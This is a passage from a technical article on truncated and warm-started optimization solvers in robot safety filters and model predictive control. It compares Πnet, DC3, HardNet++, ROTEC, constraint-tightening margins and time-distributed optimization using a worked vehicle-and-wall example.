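After K steps the layer returns the u part of z. Since z satisfies the equations by construction, the equality constraints hold after any number of steps, apart from rounding. The inequalities are guaranteed only in the limit. For the vehicle, with σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and z starting at zero, the layer returns speeds of 0, 0.25, 0.45, 0.4875, 0.475 and 0.453 m/s. Only the first two are safe. The violation grows until the fourth step and then shrinks, so in a short run an extra step can make the action less safe.

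In a predictive filter, a truncated plan from this layer therefore satisfies the model exactly but may pass through an obstacle or require more than an actuator can deliver. The result is easy to check because all the error is in the inequalities. Clipping the plan to the actuator limits afterwards doesn't repair it, because the clipped actions no longer produce the planned positions.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems with 100 and 1,000 variables, with half as many equalities and half as many inequalities. They accepted a solution if no constraint was violated by more than 10⁻³ and the objective value was within 5% of the optimum, and they report that Πnet meets both thresholds with a margin. On the smaller non-convex problems, the average violation rounded to zero at five decimal places. In a simple predictive control task, all 1,000 test cases met the 10⁻³ threshold.

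The run times depend strongly on the kind of job. OSQP, in the mode that reuses calculations between similar problems, was the stronger competitor on the convex problems:

| Convex problem | Πnet, median (slowest) | OSQP, median (slowest) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variables, one problem | 5.5 ms (6.0 ms) | 0.6 ms (2.4 ms) |
| 1,000 variables, one problem | 6.3 ms (14.5 ms) | 60 ms (950 ms) |
| 100 variables, 1,024 problems | 13 ms (14 ms) | 619 ms (675 ms) |
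| 1,000 variables, 1,024 problems | 280 ms (285 ms) | 62 s (71 s) |

A safety filter on one robot solves one small problem each period, and the ordinary solver does this nine times faster than Πnet. Πnet's advantage is in training, where a graphics processor handles a thousand problems at once. Its times on single problems also vary less because it always runs the same number of steps, but its accuracy varies as a result. OSQP runs until it meets its tolerance, so its solve time varies instead.

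These timings come from a workstation with a high-end graphics card and from problems whose constraint matrices never changed. In a barrier filter, the rows of G usually depend on the state. In every period, the layer would then have to recompute the matrix for its first step, and Grontas and colleagues estimate that this raises the amount of computation from quadratic to cubic in the number of variables.

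### DC3 and HardNet++

A simpler approach skips the projection and moves the network's output towards satisfying the constraints. DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021, popularized this approach. Its network outputs some of the variables, and the equality constraints determine the rest. Gradient steps then reduce the inequality violations while keeping the equalities satisfied. For the vehicle, each gradient step on the squared excess speed removes a fixed fraction of the excess speed. With a step size of 0.25, that fraction is one half, so the speeds are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 m/s, the same as in dual ascent.

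How much the correction reduces a violation depends heavily on its step size. On the 1,000-variable problems, Grontas and colleagues found that DC3's training diverged with the default settings, and they had to reduce the step size to 10⁻⁸ before the network learned at all. In the vehicle example, ten steps of that size would remove about a five-millionth of the excess. A correction that weak barely reduces the network's violation, and Grontas and colleagues did measure large violations for DC3 on the 1,000-variable problems.

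Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend iterative correction to nonlinear constraints of both kinds. Let r be the vector of violations at the current point and J the matrix of derivatives of the constraints. One step is

u ← u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + ηI)⁻¹ r.

Without the damping η, the step would cancel the violation exactly if the constraints were linear. It would also move parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold, which can keep the correction from ever reaching the feasible set when those boundaries are curved. Damping loosens that restriction and shortens the steps. For the vehicle, J = 1 and r = v − 0.4, so η = 1 again gives 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 m/s. The correction stops once the violation is gone, so on a single linear limit it always ends slightly outside.

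The method's convergence theorem guarantees that each step multiplies half the squared length of r by a factor below one, provided that the constraints are smooth enough, this quantity is never flat away from its minimum, and η is large enough. On the vehicle's problem with η = 1, the theorem gives a factor of a quarter, which exactly matches the observed halving of r.

Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on a predictive controller for a wheeled robot that has to steer around an elliptical obstacle. The plan covers ten steps, with 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer ran 500 iterations. They compared it with DC3, for which they reported the most favourable settings they found, and with a network that had only a penalty for violations during training. The largest violations over 100 starting positions were:

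| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Limits on speed and turning rate | 0.0099 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle | 0.0057 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

If positions are in metres, the path planned by HardNet++ cuts 3 to 4 mm into the elliptical obstacle, compared with 3.5 to 4.7 cm for DC3. But the HardNet++ plan doesn't obey the equations of motion exactly, and its largest error in those equations is ten times its largest violation of the obstacle constraint. A robot that carried out the planned actions could therefore end up closer to the obstacle than planned. DC3 doesn't have this error because it satisfies equality constraints, such as the equations of motion, by construction, as does Πnet.

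The theorem probably doesn't cover this experiment. It requires the damping η to exceed half of a smoothness constant L. Each equation for the robot's position contains the new position with coefficient 1 and, after the first step, the old one with coefficient −1. This makes L at least 2 near a feasible plan, so η must exceed 1, but Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3. The iteration can still converge with a smaller η (any positive value works for independent linear equations), but violations of 0.058 after 500 iterations show that convergence was slow or incomplete in some cases. Goertzen and colleagues give no run times. Each iteration solves a linear system whose size is the number of constraints, so 500 iterations would use much of most control periods.

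### What "hard constraint" means after a fixed number of steps

Researchers call these methods "hard-constrained" to distinguish them from networks that only had a penalty for constraint violations during training. A penalty-trained network stops once it produces its output, whereas a correction or projection layer can usually reduce the violation further if it has more time. Grontas and colleagues also call their outputs "feasible-by-design", and explain that the layer comes as close as desired to the exact projection, given enough steps.

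The convergence theorems guarantee that, for a given problem and tolerance, some number of steps is enough. A controller fixes the number of steps first, so it needs a bound on the violation after that many steps for every problem it may have to solve. Getting this bound from a theorem requires knowing the theorem's constants. This is easy for the vehicle, where ten dual updates leave about a thousandth of the initial excess. For Πnet with linear constraints, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, but that factor depends on the constraint matrices.

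In practice, designers choose the number of steps by experiment. Grontas and colleagues try 50, 100 and so on up to 400 steps on 150 sample problems, using random points in place of the network's outputs. For the large non-convex problems, they chose 350 steps with the original matrices, but only 50 after rescaling the rows and columns to similar sizes. Bad scaling can therefore increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy. This is a sensible way to tune a layer, but a problem unlike the 150 samples may need more steps.

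Test results with no violations need the same care. Alizadeh and Tabassum trained networks to set the transmit powers of base stations so that every user gets a minimum data rate. One network ends in an exact QP layer and another in a DC3-style correction. They report a violation probability of zero for both, though they say that truncating the correction may leave the output infeasible. Each of their test sets has 5,000 samples. If violations occurred in one of every 1,700 problems on average, a set of 5,000 independent samples would contain none about 5% of the time. At the vehicle's 20 actions per second, one violation per 1,700 problems would mean a violation roughly every 85 seconds.

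The time saved by the correction also depends on the size of the problem. With 5 users it took 0.69 ms, compared with 2.91 ms for the exact layer. With 24 users the times were 4.99 and 5.85 ms. When the saving is this small, the exact layer may be the better choice because it has a clear stopping test.

### Different iteration budgets in training and deployment

The number of steps often changes between training and deployment. Alizadeh and Tabassum run 5 correction steps in training and 100 in deployment. They also switch from gradient steps, which take little compute to differentiate, to Newton's method, which also takes the curvature of the violation into account. In their comparison, only Newton's method brought the violations to zero. It needed about 20 iterations with an untrained network and about 10 with a trained one, because training had moved the raw outputs closer to the feasible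 set.

Adding steps after training is usually harmless. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 steps and then varied the number. More steps reduced the constraint violation and left the cost unchanged. Removing a few steps was often acceptable, but with only two steps the cost got worse too. A slow onboard computer forces the solver to use fewer steps, so a team that trains on a workstation should test the layer with the number of steps the onboard computer can complete, or train with that number from the start.

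In the same study, leaving the layer out of training and adding it only in deployment didn't affect the violation, since the final layer was identical. However, it raised the average excess cost from 0.2% to 2.2% for about the same training time.

A less visible problem is that a truncated solver's error grows with the distance between the network's raw output and the feasible set. An exact filter returns 0.4 m/s whether the network proposes 1 or 5 m/s, so training through it does not push the network toward the lower proposal. After three dual updates, a truncated solver returns 0.475 m/s for the 1 m/s proposal and 0.975 m/s for the 5 m/s proposal. In closed loop, the vehicle would come to rest 7.1 cm inside the wall in the first case and 36 cm inside it in the second. Retraining the network can therefore make a previously adequate number of updates inadequate, even if the solver is unchanged.

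One simple remedy is to bound the raw output. Alizadeh and Tabassum applied a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, before the correction, and it gave the fewest violations among the functions they tried. Another simple remedy is a training penalty on raw outputs far from the feasible set. In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) studied the gradients of projection layers and recommended an additional loss term, though they aimed to make training more robust, not to protect against truncation.

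### Gradients at an unconverged point

Training through the layer requires the derivative of its output with respect to the raw output. Chen and colleagues obtain it by differentiating the KKT conditions at the optimum, the approach that Amos and Kolter introduced. For the vehicle with a fixed distance to the wall and an active limit, this gives

dv + dλ = du_nom and (v − αh)dλ + λ dv = 0,

and therefore

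dv/du_nom = (v − αh) / (v − αh − λ).

At the exact solution, v = αh, so the derivative is zero, as it should be when the limit alone determines the speed. After one dual update, the formula's denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined. After three updates, v = 0.475 and λ = 0.525, and the formula gives −0.17, which has the wrong sign because the actual derivative of the truncated output is +0.125. After ten updates, the formula gives −0.001, which is close enough for most purposes.

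Applying the chain rule to every step, which is called unrolling, avoids this error and gives +0.125, the derivative of the function the machine will actually use. Unrolling works for DC3 and HardNet++ because each of their steps is differentiable. But the computer has to store the intermediate results, and Grontas and colleagues warn that the memory and computation can become prohibitive.

Πnet differentiates the condition that another Douglas–Rachford step would leave p unchanged. The true limit is unavailable, so it uses the last computed p instead. With linear constraints, this substitution harms the gradient less than it does in the KKT formula, because each step is a linear map plus a constant, apart from the clipping, and its derivative depends only on which entries the clip changes. In the vehicle example, the clip is active from the first computed p onwards, so the formula gives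 the correct derivative of zero even while the returned speeds are still far from 0.4 m/s. The gradient is wrong if the iteration stops while the wrong entries are clipped, or if the solver for the gradient's own linear system stops too early.

Grontas and colleagues compared these gradients with numerical estimates on two problems and found that the error fell quickly as the linear solver ran more iterations. They computed the projection with 200 steps for this comparison but used 50 in the tuned layer for their large non-convex problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much error a shorter projection would add. A wrong gradient can produce a poorly trained network, but it doesn't change whether the action computed in deployment meets the constraints.

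## Designing the problem so that early stopping stays safe

With a cold start, a truncated dual solver drives the vehicle into the wall because its iterates approach the speed limit from above. The designer can tighten the constraint, as for solver tolerances, but by enough to cover the truncation error, or choose an algorithm that never leaves the permitted region, so that the controller can stop it at any moment. Predictive controllers can also reuse most of the plan from the previous period.

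### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the solver works with the limit αh − m instead of αh, where m is the margin. After k dual updates from λ = 0, the vehicle's speed is

v = αh − m + 0.5^k(1 − αh + m).

The last term is the truncation error. It grows with m, because a lower limit is further from the proposed 1 m/s. At the wall, where h = 0, three updates without a margin leave an error of 0.125 m/s. A margin of 0.125 m/s is still too small, because it raises the error to 0.141 m/s and the vehicle keeps moving towards the wall at 0.016 m/s. The error has to be no larger than the margin, which requires

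m ≥ 0.5^k(1 − αh)/(1 − 0.5^k).

The right side is largest at the wall, where it equals 1/7 m/s for k = 3.

With this margin, three updates give a speed of 1.75h wherever the filter acts, below the limit of 2h. The vehicle drives at 0.35 m/s at h = 0.2 m and never touches the wall. A fully converged solver meets the stricter limit exactly, so the vehicle stops where 2h = 1/7, 7.1 cm short of the wall. A team that installs a faster computer and lets the solver converge will therefore get a more conservative vehicle unless it also reduces the margin.

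If the vehicle can't reverse, the tightened problem has no solution closer than 7.1 cm, although standing still there is safe. Three updates per period bring the vehicle into that region, where the updates still return 1.75h but a solver that tests for infeasibility would report an error.

Each additional update roughly halves the required margin. With ten updates, the margin takes up only 0.5 mm of space, which is how far inside the wall the vehicle would stop without it. Both distances grow in proportion to the speed that the network proposes, so the controller has to clip proposed speeds to the largest value used in the calculation.

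The margin can also vary with the state. With m = (1 − αh)/7, three updates return exactly αh, the same speed as the exact filter. This works because the vehicle's truncation error has a simple formula. In a larger problem, the designer usually has only an upper bound on the error, and the gap between that bound and the actual error reduces performance.

For a plan of several steps, a constant margin is not enough, because next period's solver starts from a plan that already contains errors. *Distributed Model Predictive Control Under Inexact Primal-Dual Gradient Optimization* (Su, Shi and Sun, 2019) uses a margin that grows along the plan. Suppose the vehicle's plan must stay 1 mm from the wall at its first step, 2 mm at its second, and so on up to 20 mm at its twentieth, and the truncated solver may miss each of these by up to 1 mm. The sixth step is then at least 5 mm from the wall. One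 period later it becomes the fifth step of the shifted plan, where the required distance is 5 mm. The last step needs a terminal set that keeps the full 20 mm.

Su and colleagues consider several subsystems that share a limit. The total margin must be smaller than the limit, so with N steps and l subsystems, the tolerance for each must be below 1/(Nl) of the limit. For 20 steps and four subsystems, that is 1.25% of the limit.

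### An algorithm whose iterates stay feasible

The margin above depends on knowing how many updates the solver will complete, but this number can change from one period to the next when several tasks share a processor. *ROTEC* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a solver for this situation whose iterates satisfy the constraints from the start.

Let sᵢ be the distance from the action u to the i-th limit. The method uses the modified barrier function

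B(u, λ) = cost(u) − Σ λᵢ log(β sᵢ),

where β is a large constant. The logarithm is zero where sᵢ = 1/β, so the solution lies on or inside a limit tightened by 1/β. An ordinary interior-point solver gradually removes its logarithmic term. Here the term stays, and the multipliers λᵢ adjust instead.

The solver follows a primal-dual flow, a pair of differential equations in an artificial time. The action moves in the direction that lowers B, and each multiplier changes at a rate proportional to −log(β sᵢ) but never falls below zero. For the vehicle at h = 0.2 m, with a rate constant of 1, the equations are

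dv/dη = 1 − v − λ/(0.4 − v), dλ/dη = −log(β(0.4 − v)).

With β = 100, the tightened limit is 0.39 m/s. If the process starts at v = 0.36 m/s with λ = 0, the proposal of 1 m/s pulls the speed up. Once the speed passes 0.39 m/s, the logarithm turns negative and λ starts to grow. The push λ/(0.4 − v) then grows because λ is rising and 0.4 − v is shrinking. The speed turns back at about 0.394 m/s and settles at 0.39 m/s. A controller that stops the process at any moment gets a speed below 0.4 m/s.

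The general proof compares the same two effects on B. Along the flow, changes in the action lower B and changes in the multipliers raise it. Near a limit, the lowering effect grows like 1/s², while the raising effect grows only like (log s)², so B decreases close to the boundary. Since B would have to become infinite for the action to reach the boundary, the action never reaches it. Where several limits meet, their effects could cancel only if the permitted region had no interior, and the method assumes that it has one. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also prove that the flow converges exponentially to the tightened solution.

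The starting point must lie strictly inside the limits. For the vehicle, standing still qualifies as long as h is positive. With β = 100 and the solver run to convergence, the vehicle stops 5 mm from the wall, compared with 7.1 cm for the fixed margin. A larger β reduces this distance further, but it also narrows the band in which the multiplier can build up before the speed reaches the limit.

### Finite steps

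A computer follows the flow in finite steps, which can cross the boundary that the continuous flow never would. For example, a step of 0.1 from v = 0.36 m/s and λ = 0 takes the vehicle to 0.424 m/s. The next logarithm has a negative argument, so the solver returns NaN. The original analysis was in continuous time and relied on sufficiently small steps, without a rule for choosing them.

*Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) gives a rule for limiting the solver's step length. Before each step, the solver calculates the distance from the current point to every limit and shortens the step so that the point can't travel farther than the distance to the nearest one. It keeps the multipliers from becoming negative in the same way. Because the rule ignores the direction of travel, the solver slows down even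 when it is moving parallel to a nearby limit. If a point lands on the edge of the allowed region, the action is still feasible, but the step length becomes zero and the solver makes no more progress until the next period.

The printed rule needs a correction because it divides the distance by the length of the constraint row, which gives a safe step only if that length is at least 1. For the badly scaled row 0.01v ≤ 0.004 from the discussion of tolerances, the true distance to the limit at 0.3 m/s is 0.1 m/s, but the printed formula would allow a step of 10 m/s. Dividing each row and its limit by the row's length beforehand fixes this. The convergence proof also has a gap, since it uses an inequality that fails when a step overshoots the solution, but feasibility does not depend on the proof.

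Amiri and Hosseinzadeh simulated 1,000 flights of a small drone with a control period of 0.2 s, a ten-step plan and limits on the three inputs. They compared their rule with fixed values of the rate constant σ, which multiplies the step:

| Rate constant σ | Constraint violations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0% |
| Adjusted at every step | 0% |

The tiny fixed value is safe only because the solver hardly moves from its starting plan. The simple controller that supplies the end of each plan then flies the drone, and the drone's inputs become jerky. With the adjusted rate, cutting the solver's time to half the control period worsened performance by less than 0.3%.

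In real drone flights, the solver completed an average of 37 steps per period, and the constraints held throughout. The calculations ran on a powerful desktop computer, so the flights tested interruptions of varying length but did not test a small onboard processor.

### ROTEC and the gain from a shorter control period

ROTEC applies the flow to a command governor, an added stage that adjusts the command given to an existing controller. At each period, the governor considers the commands that keep the predicted response within all limits and picks the one closest to the desired command. The prediction assumes the command stays constant, so if the previous period's command was acceptable for all future time, it is still acceptable now, and the solver starts from it.

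An interrupted solver can return a command that is feasible but worse than the old one. ROTEC therefore accepts a new command v only if

‖v − r‖² ≤ ‖v_old − r‖² − ‖v − v_old‖²,

where r is the desired command. Otherwise it keeps v_old. The exact solution always passes, because it is the projection of r onto a convex set and the angle at a projection is never less than 90 degrees. ROTEC runs this test and computes the actuator input at every solver step. When the processor interrupts it, the input is already in memory.

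Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested ROTEC on a simulated car that must not roll over. The processor also ran another task that needed up to 30 ms of every 100 ms. An ordinary governor took up to about 200 ms, so it could run only once every 300 ms. Its squared tracking error was 1.82 times that of an ideal governor running every 100 ms. ROTEC ran every 100 ms in whatever time was left, and its error was 1.34 times the ideal on average. It also prevented rollover in 2,000 runs of a severe swerve. When ROTEC had only 10 microseconds per period, the car followed the steering command more slowly but still stayed within its limits.

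*Implementing Optimization-Based Control Tasks in Cyber-Physical Systems With Limited Computing Capacity* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment in which one laptop processor ran MPC for two electric motors. The intended control period was 20 ms, but each solve could take 150 ms. Lengthening the period to 300 ms raised the squared tracking error by 39% for one motor and 62% for the other. Keeping the 20 ms period and stopping the solver early raised the error by only 4% and 9%.

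In both experiments, frequent approximate solutions gave better control than infrequent exact ones. Neither experiment used the later step rule, so they avoided violations only because their steps happened to be small enough.

### Why a feasible plan is enough

In MPC, the shifted plan provides the feasible start. Suppose a plan of actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} takes the model through the states x₁, …, x_N. These actions and states all satisfy the constraints, and x_N lies in a terminal set where a known controller κ satisfies the constraints and keeps the state inside the set.

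The machine applies u₀. If the model is exact, it arrives at x₁. Now consider the plan

u₁, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N).

The states of the shifted plan are x₂, …, x_N and one new state. The old plan satisfied the constraints at x₂ to x_N. The new action κ(x_N) is permissible because x_N lies in the terminal set, and the new state is also in that set because κ keeps the state there. The shifted plan is therefore feasible, and the same argument applies in the next period.

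In the vehicle's three-step plan, the terminal controller keeps the vehicle still, which is possible at any distance from the wall. The original plan and the shifted one therefore both end at 0.146 m.

This argument does not require the plan to be optimal. Any feasible plan guarantees a feasible plan at the next step, so a controller that starts with one can stay safe even if no later solve converges. "Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)" (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) is the classic treatment.

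Stability, meaning that the system also reaches its target, requires the controller to check the cost of each new plan. If each step under κ lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step, the shifted plan costs less than the old plan by at least the cost of the first step, which the machine has already taken. If the controller also accepts a new plan only when it is feasible and costs no more than the shifted one, the cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target.

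The riskiest assumption is that the model is exact. If a wheel slips and the vehicle is 2 mm closer to the wall than predicted, a plan that ended exactly at the wall now ends 2 mm past it. A growing margin like the one Su and colleagues use can absorb such errors if it covers both model and solver errors. Feasibility must also hold for the actions as the machine will execute them. When a solver treats the states as separate unknowns and stops early, the controller should run the planned actions through the model and check the resulting states.

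### A nonlinear model

When the dynamics are nonlinear, even a converged QP may use a slightly wrong model of the machine. Kamaldar (2026), in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control*, writes the dynamics exactly as A(x, u)x + B(x, u)u, where the matrices depend on the state and the action. Each iteration calculates the matrices along the last predicted path, holds them fixed and solves a QP. The solution gives a new predicted path, which the next iteration uses to recalculate the matrices. If the loop stops early, the matrices in the last QP were calculated along a slightly different path from the one the machine will follow.

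Kamaldar's terminal controller has a similar mismatch because it is linear and the machine is nonlinear. The method compensates by doubling the weights used to calculate the terminal cost. If the cost of a step is 1, the terminal cost then falls by at least 2 under the linear model. The nonlinear remainder shrinks with the square of the distance from the target, so in a small enough terminal set it reduces this fall by at most 1, leaving the fall of at least 1 that the stability argument requires. The drawback is a smaller terminal set, which the plan may need more steps to reach.

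The doubling does not correct the middle of the plan. For that part, Kamaldar shows that near the target each iteration multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor, and that this factor is smaller closer to the target. In a simulated quadrotor the factor was 0.354 at the start, so seven iterations would reduce the error by a factor of more than a thousand. The analysis assumes that no constraint is active, so it gives no iteration count for situations in which a safety constraint limits the action. In those situations, the plan still needs to be checked against the nonlinear model.

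### The computation governor

*Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor* (Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky, 2024) combines tightening with a way of making each problem easier. Its MPC drives a linear system to a setpoint and uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), the operator-splitting scheme on which OSQP is based.

In each period, the controller tightens every constraint by Σ. It stops ADMM only when the primal residual and the estimated distance to the exact solution are both at most Σ. Since the residual is no larger than the tightening, the plan satisfies the original constraints.

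The governor also moves the setpoint gradually, covering a fraction κ of the remaining distance to the new setpoint, with κ between 0 and 1. (This κ is a number, unlike the terminal controller above.) The new problem then stays close to the previous one, so the previous solution is a good starting point. The equivalent for the vehicle would be to reduce the proposed speed before it reaches the filter. Lowering the proposal from 1 to 0.5 m/s would halve the three-update margin to 1/14 m/s.

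Tightening and solver error affect each other. A larger Σ permits a larger error, which can take the system further from its setpoint. The problem then changes more between periods, and the update rule increases Σ. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky bound the effect in each direction by a constant. If the product of these two constants is smaller than the product of the rates at which tightening and error decay on their own, both shrink and the problem remains feasible.

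These bounds require several constants, including the convergence rate of ADMM and the sensitivity of the solution to changes in state and setpoint. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky estimate them by sampling, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the samples. The constants can also make the stopping test very strict. In their numerical example, the convergence rate is 0.999 per iteration, and the test multiplies the change over the last two iterations by at least 999 to bound the remaining distance.

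The example is a point mass with an unstable equilibrium and a three-step plan:

| | Average iterations | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation governor, inexact solves | 311 | 6.10 s |
| Original setpoints, exact solves | 550 | 7.64 s |
| Governor's setpoints, exact solves | 1,380 | 19.14 s |

The governor reduced the iterations by 43% but the time by only 20%, because it adds calculations of its own. The last row shows that gradual setpoints alone did not help here, so the saving came from the looser stopping test. For most of the run, Σ was about 0.0003, which is 0.15% of the position limit of 0.2 but 15% of the speed limit of 0.002. Using one margin for every constraint is wasteful unless the designer scales the constraints first.

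The governor does not fix the number of ADMM iterations. If the control period ends before ADMM passes its test, the plan has no guarantee.

### Choosing a remedy

The methods differ most in what the designer must know beforehand:

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Solver may stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tightening | Error bound for every admissible problem after k steps | After k steps | A permanent distance from the limit |
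| Feasible iterates | A strictly feasible start in every period | At any time | Slow steps near limits, and a small margin 1/β |
| Shifted plan with acceptance test | Exact model or margin, terminal set, first feasible plan | At any time | Weaker feedback when the solver rarely improves the plan |
| Computation governor | Convergence and sensitivity constants | After passing its test | Slower response to new setpoints |

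Fixed tightening is usually the simplest choice for a small barrier filter on a dedicated processor. The solver needs no changes, and there is time to run enough steps to make the margin negligible. Fixed tightening is a poor choice when the error bound is loose, because the machine gives up space in every period to cover an error that may never occur.

Feasible iterates suit processors with unpredictable loads, and they fit MPC particularly well because the previous plan, shifted forward in time, supplies the starting point. A barrier filter has no such plan, so its designer has to find a strictly safe action, such as standing still, for every state. An aircraft or a walking robot may have no simple action of this kind.

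The computation governor makes sense when the setpoint changes in large jumps and a slower response is acceptable. It needs the most analysis of the four, and van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky tested it only in simulation.

All of them still need a margin for rounding error. In the rollover and motor experiments β was 10⁵, so the limits were tightened by only 0.00001. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 500 are three times that far apart, so an iterate that is feasible in exact arithmetic could violate the limit after rounding.

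## Starting the solver from a previous or predicted solution

Successive problems in a control loop are usually almost the same, because the state changes little in one control period. A warm start therefore starts the solver from an earlier or predicted solution instead of a default point. When the vehicle moves from 0.2 to 0.18 m, the exact speed falls from 0.4 to 0.36 m/s and the multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.64. A dual solver that starts from λ = 0 has an initial error of 0.64, compared with 0.04 if it starts from the last multiplier. Each update halves the error, so getting within 0.001 m/s takes ten updates from zero and six from the last multiplier. The warm start saves four updates however tight the tolerance is, so the percentage saved is smaller when the solver has to be very accurate.

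### What to carry over

The dual method computes the speed from λ, so the program has to store the multiplier. If it stores only the last speed and resets λ to zero, one update at 0.18 m gives 0.68 m/s. With the stored multiplier, one update gives 0.38 m/s. OSQP needs both the primal variables and the multipliers. Each multiplier has to stay with its constraint, so if a program sorts obstacles by distance and two swap places, it has to swap their multipliers too.

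An active-set solver carries over its working set. If the same constraints are still active, solving the first linear system gives the exact solution, which in this example is v = 0.36 m/s and λ = 0.64. Each constraint that has entered or left the active set usually adds at least one iteration.

Much of what people call warm-starting is really the reuse of setup work, such as factorized matrices. Dinh separated the two effects on 60 successive MPC problems for a walking robot, each with a ten-step plan. The solve times in milliseconds were:

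| Solver | New solver object each time | Same object, old solution discarded | Same object, old solution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAQP (dual active-set) | 0.268 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| ProxQP (proximal) | 0.138 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| OSQP (first-order) | 1.332 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

Keeping the solver object between solves made DAQP about 25 times faster, and warm starting made it only a further 1.22 times faster. Only the linear term of the objective changed between these problems. In a barrier filter, the constraint rows usually change too, so the solver could reuse less.

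OSQP's warm start seems useless in this comparison because the solver tests for convergence only every 25 iterations by default. When Dinh made it test after every iteration, warm-started solves stopped after one to five iterations. They were 5.6 times faster than solves without a warm start for the smallest changes between problems and 1.3 times faster for the largest. However, *Co-designing a Programmable RISC-V Accelerator for MPC-based Energy and Thermal Management* (2025), which runs OSQP on an embedded processor, warns that frequent convergence tests can slow the solver on such hardware. If a controller always runs 25 iterations, the warm start improves accuracy instead of speed.

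### Why interior-point solvers gain less

At the end of an interior-point solve, for each constraint, either the distance to the limit, s, or the multiplier, λ, is almost zero, though both must stay positive. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (Cummins, Santamaria and O'Donoghue, 2026) explains that this makes the old solution a poor starting point, because the solver can make slow progress from so close to the boundary.

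Suppose the vehicle's limit was 1.2 m/s in the last period, so that v = 1, s = 0.2 and λ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A wall then appears 2 cm ahead and the limit drops to 0.04 m/s. A full step would reduce s by about 1.16 and make it negative, so the solver can take only 17% of that step. After this, s is almost zero and λ has hardly grown, so the following step is even shorter.

A common remedy is to move the old solution away from the boundary. Cummins and colleagues make three copies of it and raise every s and λ to at least 10⁻¹² in the first, 10⁻⁶ in the second and 10⁻³ in the third. The solver starts from the copy that appears closest to the central path, the curve that solutions follow as the products sλ gradually decrease. On a set of benchmark QPs, this reduced the median number of iterations from 18 to 4 when the problem data changed by 0.01%, and from 17 to 13 when they changed by 10%.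 The median speedups were 2.28 and 1.28.

Interior-point solvers can benefit from a warm start. In a simulated MPC loop with a 40-step plan, warm starting cut the median number of iterations from 13 to 3. The test was favourable because the active set hardly changed, with between 80 and 82 of the 880 inequality constraints active at every step.

### A few iterations per period

The starting point affects only the solve time if the solver always runs to convergence, but it also affects the action if the solver stops early. The vehicle can then receive different commands at the same distance from the wall, depending on the multiplier stored from the previous solve. Tests and logs therefore have to include that multiplier as well as the state.

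Time-distributed optimization deliberately uses this memory. In each period, the controller runs a fixed number ℓ of iterations, continuing from the last estimate, without waiting for convergence. In *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019) analyse the solver and the machine as two coupled dynamical systems.

Let eₖ be the distance between the estimate and the exact solution in period k, and let Δxₖ be the change in the state until the next period. If the exact solution moves by at most b times the change in the state, the old estimate is at most eₖ + b‖Δxₖ‖ from the new solution. The ℓ iterations multiply this distance by a factor a(ℓ) below one, so

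eₖ₊₁ ≤ a(ℓ)(eₖ + b‖Δxₖ‖).

For the vehicle with one dual update per period, the formula is exact with a = ½ and b = 2 per second. At h = 0.2 m with λ = 0, the first update gives 0.7 m/s, which is 0.3 m/s above the limit. The vehicle then moves 3.5 cm, so the next excess is ½(0.3 + 2 × 0.035) = 0.185 m/s.

The two systems can reinforce each other, since a larger error makes the vehicle move further and a larger movement increases the error. In the long run, an excess of at most e moves the vehicle by at most 0.1e per period (with e in m/s and the movement in metres), and a movement of at most d per period leaves an excess of at most 2d. The product of the two factors is 0.2, which is less than one, so both the movement and the error shrink to zero.

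Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove stability in general under these conditions:

- The exact controller is stable and tolerates small errors in its action.
- The exact solution changes at most in proportion to the state.
- The solver converges at least linearly when it starts near the solution.
- The number of iterations ℓ is large enough to keep the product of the two factors below one.
- Outside disturbances are small.

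To guarantee constraint satisfaction, the machine must also start in a set that it would never leave under the exact controller, even with small errors in the control action. The first estimate must be accurate enough, and ℓ may have to be larger.

The vehicle example shows that a stable system can still be unsafe. If each update removed only 5% of the error instead of half, the product of the two factors would be 3.8 and the theorem would no longer apply. The vehicle would still eventually settle at the wall, but starting from 0.2 m with λ = 0, it would first go 36 cm past it.

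These results also cover nonlinear MPC that solves one QP per period, where earlier proofs left out inequality constraints. Liao-McPherson and colleagues caution that the iteration counts from their theorems are likely to be conservative. The theorems show that some finite number of iterations is enough, but an engineer has to find a usable number another way.

### A wall that appears suddenly

With one warm-started update per period, the result depends on where the vehicle first detects the wall. In both cases below it is travelling at 1 m/s with λ = 0:

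| Period | Wall first seen at 0.2 m: h | Command | Wall first seen at 0.02 m: h | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 mm | 0.70 m/s | 20 mm | 0.52 m/s |
| 2 | 165 mm | 0.52 m/s | −6 mm | 0.25 m/s |
| 3 | 139 mm | 0.40 m/s | −19 mm | 0.11 m/s |
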